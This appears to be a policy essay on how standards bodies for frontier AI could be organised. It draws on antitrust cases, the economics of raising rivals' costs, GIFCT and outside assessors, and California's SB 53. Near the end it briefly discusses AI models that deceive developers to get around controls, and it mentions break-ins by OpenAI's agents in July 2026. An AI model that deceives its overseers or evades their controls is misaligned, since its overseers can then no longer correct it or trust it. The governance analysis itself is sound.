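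A statute would not make every related agreement lawful. If the law told developers to stop at one threshold and they privately agreed to stop at a lower one, the lower limit would still be their own agreement. Agreeing to do only what the law required would also expose them to antitrust liability. The case against the German carmakers centered on their promise not to clean exhaust better than the law required.

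## The cases compared on competition and accountability

The table lists the bodies roughly from loosest to tightest, with answers to the five questions for each. The planned Standards Authority comes last because its founders have not settled its powers.

| Body | Who may join? | Who decides? | What must members disclose? | Who checks? | What happens to a violator? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
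| FS-ISAC (banks' security data) | Financial firms | Each member | Whatever they choose | Nobody | Nothing | Federation |
| CHAI (health AI) | Almost any organisation in the field | Each member | Nothing, since model cards are optional | Nobody | Nothing | Federation |
| Frontier Model Forum | Firms with frontier models and a safety record | Each member | Safety guidelines on entry, then whatever they choose | The Forum, on entry only | No published sanction | Federation |
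| ASIAS (flight data) | Airlines and other aviation organisations | Each member | Some of its own data, in return for access | Nobody | No access for those who share nothing | Federation |
| CAST (airline accidents) | Airlines, aircraft makers, unions, government | Each member | Whatever they choose | FAA inspectors, in part | Nothing from CAST, perhaps closer FAA surveillance | Federation |
| WANO (nuclear, worldwide) | Nuclear operators | Each operator | Whatever visiting peers need to see | Teams of peers | Criticism from peers | Federation |
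| Responsible Care before 2005 | The trade association's members | The association wrote codes, firms set targets | A yearly self-assessment | The member itself | Removal, in theory | Federation |
| Responsible Care since 2005 | The same | The association | Management systems, to an auditor | Independent auditors | Removal, in theory | Weak alliance |
| Chemical distributors | Distributors that accept reviews | The association | Policies and site access, to an auditor | An independent auditing firm | Expulsion | Alliance |
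| INPO (nuclear, US) | Nuclear utilities | INPO | Plant data and access | Inspectors from INPO and other utilities | A bad grade and dearer insurance | Alliance |
| NERC since 2007 (electricity) | Utilities, by law | NERC, if FERC approves | Breaches of the standards | NERC and FERC | Legal penalties | Alliance |
| FINRA (brokers) | Brokers, by law | FINRA, under the SEC | Whatever examiners need | FINRA's examiners | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Alliance |
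| Standards Authority (planned) | Frontier developers, on unknown terms | Unknown | Incidents, not yet defined | Accredited auditors | Unknown | Undecided |

No voluntary body in the table has imposed an effective penalty without outside help. The chemical distributors' association relied on manufacturers, and INPO relies on an insurer and a regulator. The founders of the Standards Authority therefore need to decide who would respond to a failed audit, as well as what the charter allows. Insurers, cloud providers and large customers could all fill this role if they agreed to read the audit results.

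Whether a body inspects its members is a weaker indicator of its power over them. WANO's reviewers look at much the same things as INPO's, but an operator risks far less by ignoring WANO's reviewers.

All five questions are about the members. None covers rivals that may have to meet a standard they had no say in, or the people an accident would hurt.

### Two ways to misuse a standards body

A boiler can explode if it runs dry, so boilers carry a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low. Hydrolevel sold a version with a time delay and won a customer from the established maker, McDonnell & Miller. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit with over 90,000 members, wrote the safety code for these devices. The code was advisory, but many federal, state and local rules incorporated ASME's codes.

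A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, and the company then wrote to ASME to ask whether a device with a feature like Hydrolevel's complied. ASME passed the letter to the same chairman, who prepared the answer. The answer, sent on ASME stationery and signed by a full-time employee, in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers from buying the product.

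Hydrolevel sued, and in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) the US Supreme Court held ASME itself liable, even though the scheme was not meant to benefit ASME. The subcommittee's officials had appeared to speak for the society, and its reputation gave their statements influence. The Court reasoned that if ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have an incentive to know as little as possible about what its officials were doing.

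McDonnell & Miller needed only a helpful interpretation of the code, not a change to it. An AI standards body will have to interpret its rules constantly, for example by deciding whether an updated model counts as a new one that needs fresh tests. If an engineer on loan from one developer drafts the answer to a question about another developer's product, the body could repeat ASME's mistake. It could reduce the risk by letting the affected firm reply before it publishes an interpretation, and by naming the people who wrote it.

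The steel industry used a cruder method. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. The code approved steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings, and a maker of plastic conduit asked the association to approve its product too. One of the association's professional panels agreed. The proposal then needed a simple majority of the members at the 1980 annual meeting.

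The country's largest maker of steel conduit and its allies recruited 230 new members to vote the proposal down at the meeting, according to Quimbee's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.*, a summary for law students. The proposal lost 394 to 390. Lumbard, a federal appeals judge, recorded that a jury later awarded the plastic company $3.8 million before trebling.

The steel company argued that it was protected by the law on lobbying because it had only tried to influence a code that governments adopt. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Supreme Court disagreed because the association was a private body whose members included firms with a financial interest in keeping a competitor out. Following the association's rules did not protect the company either. The Court held that a standard can be expected to help competition only if the body that sets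 it has safeguards against bias from members with such interests.

The association's members included firefighters, insurers, academics and labour representatives, but anyone could join and vote, so a broad membership was not enough to protect it from packed meetings. An AI body with three founders would have the opposite weakness, because the firms with the strongest interest in the result would already have a majority without packing a meeting.

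Excluding everyone with an interest in the outcome would leave few people who understand the tests. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior: The Hydrolevel Case* (2011) argues that interested people can properly serve on a standards committee if the committee balances their interests, members disclose those interests, and everyone works in good faith toward a document that is fair to all. For frontier AI, a balanced committee would need seats for open-weight developers and for deployers such as hospitals and banks.

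### A rule that costs everyone can still favour the largest

A standard can damage small rivals without any misconduct. In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a strategy they called "raising rivals' costs", in which a firm can gain from a rule that makes its own product more expensive if the rule burdens its competitors more.

Suppose a rule adds $1 to a large developer's cost of serving each customer and $4 to its rivals' cost. The rivals raise their prices, and the market price goes up by $2. The large developer then earns $1 more per customer than before, as long as it doesn't lose too many of them. In general it gains on each sale whenever

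Δ*P* > Δ*C*,

where Δ*P* is the rise in the market price and Δ*C* is the rise in its own cost per sale.

A safety assessment harms competition differently, because a developer pays for it once, however many customers it has. An assessment that costs $20 million takes 0.1% of the revenue of a firm earning $20 billion a year, but 20% of the revenue of a firm earning $100 million. If the smaller firm normally keeps 15% of its revenue as profit, the assessment turns a $15 million annual profit into a $5 million loss. A firm in that position will probably sell itself, leave the market or never enter.

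The large firm may even recover the cost of its own assessment. If it picks up $50 million of the sales that the smaller firm leaves behind and keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar, it gains $20 million, which covers that cost. If two such rivals leave, it profits from the rule.

A developer that supports expensive tests may sincerely believe they are necessary, and it may be right. A self-interested firm could support the same tests, so support alone doesn't show that a developer wants to harm its competitors. Critics would do better to ask whether a cheaper rule would protect the public equally well.

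The cheapest fix is often to change who pays. Suppose five firms with annual revenue of $20 billion each and one with $100 million all need the $20 million assessment, for a total cost of $120 million. If the body charged every firm the same percentage of revenue, the rate would be about 0.12%. Each large firm would pay $24 million instead of $20 million, and the small one would pay $120,000. The large firms would object to the subsidy, but it would cost each of them only an extra 0.02% of revenue and would largely answer the charge that they want to keep others out.

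The other obvious fix is to exempt developers below a threshold. A developer whose model cannot do anything dangerous doesn't need a $20 million assessment, and developers of the most capable models mostly have far more than $100 million to spend. The hard cases are small firms that get close to the frontier cheaply, by distilling a stronger model or training an open-weight one further. An exemption based on revenue would let these firms skip tests that their models need. An exemption based on what the model can do is safer, but somebody has to run at least a short, cheap test to find out who qualifies.

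Open-weight models raise a further difficulty because other people modify them. If a thousand users each train a modified version, assessing every version separately at $20 million would cost $20 billion, and most of those users have no revenue. The body could instead assess the original model once, with testers who try to remove its safeguards through more training. This would be a tougher test than the one for closed models, but it reflects a real difference in risk.

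Such a test would still let a harmless open-weight model pass. If the testers remove every safeguard and the model remains useless for making a weapon, its developer should be free to release it. A rule that every developer must monitor its users would forbid the release anyway, since an open-weight developer can't comply. Rules that prescribe a method are easier to audit than rules about results, but they are much more likely to exclude firms for no safety benefit.

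### How a common standard can help a newcomer

Without a common standard, cautious buyers tend to choose well-known companies. A hospital that can't judge a start-up's sepsis alert will probably buy from a company it already knows, even if the start-up's product is better. A credible test result gives the start-up evidence to show the hospital.

It can also replace a lot of repeated work. Suppose each bank or hospital runs its own review of a new supplier, and each review costs the supplier *r*. A common assessment costs *F*. If buyers accept the common assessment in place of their own, it saves the supplier money once the number of buyers is more than

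*F*/*r*.

When each buyer's review costs a developer $50,000, a single assessment that replaces those reviews breaks even at 40 buyers if it costs $2 million and at 400 if it costs $20 million. The same standard can therefore help or harm a small developer, depending on what the assessment costs. Chemical distributors preferred a single audit for this reason.

Some evidence comes from social media, where several large platforms set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), whose members share digital fingerprints of extremist content. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) describes how it helped JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site run by one man in Poland. Supporters of the terrorist group ISIS were posting propaganda there, and he struggled to moderate posts in Arabic. Joining GIFCT helped him find the propaganda, which gave him a less drastic option than removing everything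 in Arabic.

Small firms rarely have the money to build such tools. Douek notes that YouTube spent over $100 million on its system for detecting copyright violations. When Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, gave its customers a free tool for detecting child abuse images, it complained that firms "have to get big to get into the club" with access to such tools. Douek concludes that imposing a standard without sharing the means to meet it can create a barrier to entry. The same is very likely true of AI. A small developer could meet a standard for biological testing far more easily if the tests, and some of the specialists who interpret them, were available at little or no cost.

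### Who has to explain what to whom

JustPaste.it got the large platforms' tools but also took on many of their judgments. Members may check each match before removing anything, but Douek points out that most small firms lack the time. When a small firm deletes a post because a larger one added it to the database, it is unclear who should answer for the decision.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another. The second party can ask questions and pass judgment, and the first may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity. The definition requires only that consequences be possible.

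By this definition, a lot of admirable activity is not accountability. Publishing information, as the Frontier Model Forum does in its issue briefs, is helpful, but nobody in particular has to examine the information, and the publisher can ignore questions. Consulting people before a decision, which covers most of the work that 1,000 volunteers do for CHAI, isn't enough either, because the people consulted may have no way to judge the result.

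If a developer releases a model without running a biological test it had promised to run, it might have to answer to three audiences.

| Audience | What it can ask | What it can do | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other members | Technical questions, in private | Press the firm, withhold benefits or expel it, if the rules allow | It may tolerate conduct that profits every member |
| Government | For records, if a law gives it the power | Fine the firm or block the model | It may lack expertise, money or political will |
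| The public | Only about what it learns | Stop buying, sue, vote or complain to the press | It usually learns last |

INPO's accountability is strong to the utilities' chief executives and weak to the public, because it shows its grades to the executives but not to the public. FINRA's predecessor was formally answerable to the SEC but still overlooked that dealers were avoiding price quotes in odd eighths. Accountability to one audience doesn't easily make up for a lack of accountability to another, because each cares about different things.

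The coordinating body needs to be accountable too. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders can't tell whom to blame. A body that coordinates AI safety could make this worse. After an accident, the developer could say that its model passed the audit, the auditor that it used the approved test, and the body that its members had voted for the threshold. Bovens lists four ways to assign responsibility, which are to the organisation as a whole, to its head, to every member equally, or to each person for their own actions. He considers the last the fairest. It requires records of who did what, so the body could require a named person at the developer, the auditor and the body itself to sign off on each decision.

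### "Content cartels"

GIFCT is the closest parallel outside AI to the Frontier Model Forum's exchange of jailbreaks, and Douek's criticism of it is a useful warning. A member platform that finds a terrorist video can add a hash of it to a shared database. Another member that detects a matching upload can remove it, limit it or leave it alone. According to GIFCT's membership page, members act under their own policies, which makes GIFCT a federation.

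The platforms hesitated at first. In 2016 some executives worried that "terrorist" was too vague a label, and one predicted that governments would approach them once they heard about a central database. But European legislators were threatening to pass a law unless the companies adopted voluntary measures, and the companies announced the database by the end of that year.

Critics called CHAI a cartel because they feared it would keep start-ups out of the market. Douek instead uses "content cartels" to mean platforms that jointly remove content or users without adequate oversight. Her main complaint about GIFCT was that nobody outside it could see what was in the database, who had added an item, or how to challenge it. An error at one platform could spread to the rest. To show how bad such errors can be, she cites a case that did not involve GIFCT's database. In 2019 a French government unit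 sent the Internet Archive more than 500 addresses of supposed terrorist propaganda, which included a collection of out-of-copyright books and recordings of the Grateful Dead.

She also thought that joint action made decisions look more authoritative than they were. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, GIFCT's members announced that they had added more than 800 hashes. Outsiders couldn't tell whether these included hashes of news reports that used a few seconds of the footage, or what share of the copies of the video they covered. Counting hashes also rewards members for adding more, whether or not they are accurate.

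She accepts that cooperation works well for child abuse images, which are illegal and fairly easy to define, and possibly for footage of extreme violence. She objects most to joint decisions about lawful speech on which reasonable people disagree. Many jailbreaks resemble the clear cases, because hardly anyone has a good reason to make a model write working attack code for strangers, but dual-use questions are more like the disputed speech. If six developers train their models on the same list of forbidden prompts, a virologist whose legitimate question is on the list will get six refusals and have nowhere to appeal. This is a practical concern because the Forum has produced test datasets on such prompts.

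Douek proposed audits of accuracy and bias, more say for smaller firms, a joint appeals process, and independent overseers who could demand information. If a user won an appeal on one platform, the joint process would correct the entry for all of them. An AI version could give the virologist one place to complain and require the Forum to pass the correction on to every member, though each member would still decide whether to change its model.

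GIFCT has since become an independent non-profit, and it had 44 member companies in November (GIFCT, 2026). Seven joined in 2025, including Anthropic and TikTok, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). That year it also activated its system for responding to attacks 14 times, trained members in human rights, and published its seventh annual transparency report.

The founders still have the most power. According to GIFCT's *Governance* page, Meta, Microsoft and YouTube have permanent seats on the board, and the other members can elect up to two more, currently Discord and Twitch. A list from GIFCT (2022) also included X, formerly Twitter, which is no longer among the governing founders. In November GIFCT said it was opening another elected seat. If all the seats were filled, the founders would hold three of six and lose their majority, which would partly address Douek's complaint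 about the power of the largest firms.

Outside oversight has advanced less. An advisory committee reports each year on GIFCT's performance and priorities, and most of its members come from civil society, according to GIFCT's *Membership, Independent Advisory Committee* (2025). In Bovens's terms, the committee can pass judgment, but it only advises the board, so any consequences are informal. GIFCT is now replacing this arrangement with one it calls more flexible. The change will improve accountability only if the new advisers can demand records and publish what they find. The figures GIFCT highlighted for 2025 still measure activity, and none shows how often members removed lawful material by mistake.

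### Candour and publication

Confidentiality encourages people to admit mistakes, but their reports are useful only if somebody acts on them. Suppose engineers at several developers notice 100 near misses in a year, and they report 60 if the reports stay confidential but 20 if the reports become public. If the firms act on a quarter of the confidential reports, because nobody outside is watching, and on nine tenths of the public ones, confidentiality leads to 15 repairs and publication to 18. If the other figures stay the same, confidentiality leads to more repairs only when firms act on more than 30% of the confidential reports. These numbers are invented, but a coordinating body could collect the real ones, and it could publish the share of reports that led to a repair without identifying who made them.

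Aviation combines confidential reporting with public investigation. A pilot's report of a near miss stays confidential, but after a crash the NTSB publishes a detailed account that names the airline and the regulator's failures. AI developers could likewise keep an engineer's warning private while publishing a full account of any incident that harmed outsiders.

Firms are unlikely to publish much on their own. In 2019 Facebook, Google and Twitter all removed accounts linked to a Chinese campaign against protesters in Hong Kong, but only Twitter released its data. Researchers soon found innocent accounts among those it had removed. Twitter took most of the criticism, which Douek points out the less open platforms avoided. Disclosure is therefore another collective action problem, and requiring it of every developer removes the disadvantage of being open.

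### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 two developers let outsiders see much more than they publish. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator, had access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

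| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Six METR staff, with other evaluators getting less access | Staff of four organisations |
| What they may examine | Much of what an employee could see | Matters within an agreed scope |
| Who decides whether to publish | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | Each assessor |
| What the developer can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

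These terms meet most of Bovens's conditions. The assessors can see evidence, ask questions and pass judgment in public, and a bad report could lead the developer to lose customers or face a regulator. The obligation is weak because each developer took it on voluntarily. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank is legally required to accept its examiners, and no law guarantees METR's access.

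Redactions deserve the closest attention because readers can't tell whether a developer removed text for a good reason, such as withholding a working jailbreak or a customer's name, or to hide why its monitoring failed. The assessor could state how much the developer removed, what kind of information it was, and whether its absence changes the report's conclusion. A government agency could also read the full version. Requests for delay also need a time limit, since a warning about a model is much less useful after the developer has replaced it.

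METR works with both companies, so it has an unusual chance to compare them. It could notice, for example, that one firm treats an alarm as routine while the other investigates the same alarm for a week. It would have to make such comparisons without revealing one firm's secrets to the other, and it will need both firms' goodwill to keep its access. Having four assessors at OpenAI offers some protection against the resulting pressure to be lenient, because a lenient report would be easier to spot if another assessor had looked at the same system. That protection would be weaker if the assessors had separate scopes.

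### What California makes developers report

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not they belong to a federation or alliance. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

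Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments and of the role outside evaluators played. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The firm earning $100 million in the earlier example would be exempt from these duties, so the law limits the burden on small rivals.

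The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which is more than the Frontier Model Forum can do. But $1 million is 0.005% of revenue for a firm earning $20 billion. Because the fine depends on what a developer has promised, the law also gives firms a reason to promise less. A developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its justification within 30 days.

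The law defines a critical incident narrowly. It covers theft of model parameters or loss of control only if somebody is hurt. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents caused no reported injuries, so whether the law required OpenAI to report them probably depends on whether the agents had deceived the company and on what the test was for. A standards body could usefully set a broader definition for its members.

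SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that combines the reports and removes identifying details. Combining reports this way works well in aviation, where dozens of airlines contribute data. But because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a detailed summary may reveal which firm had an incident, so the office may have to leave out much of what outsiders would need to judge the incident.
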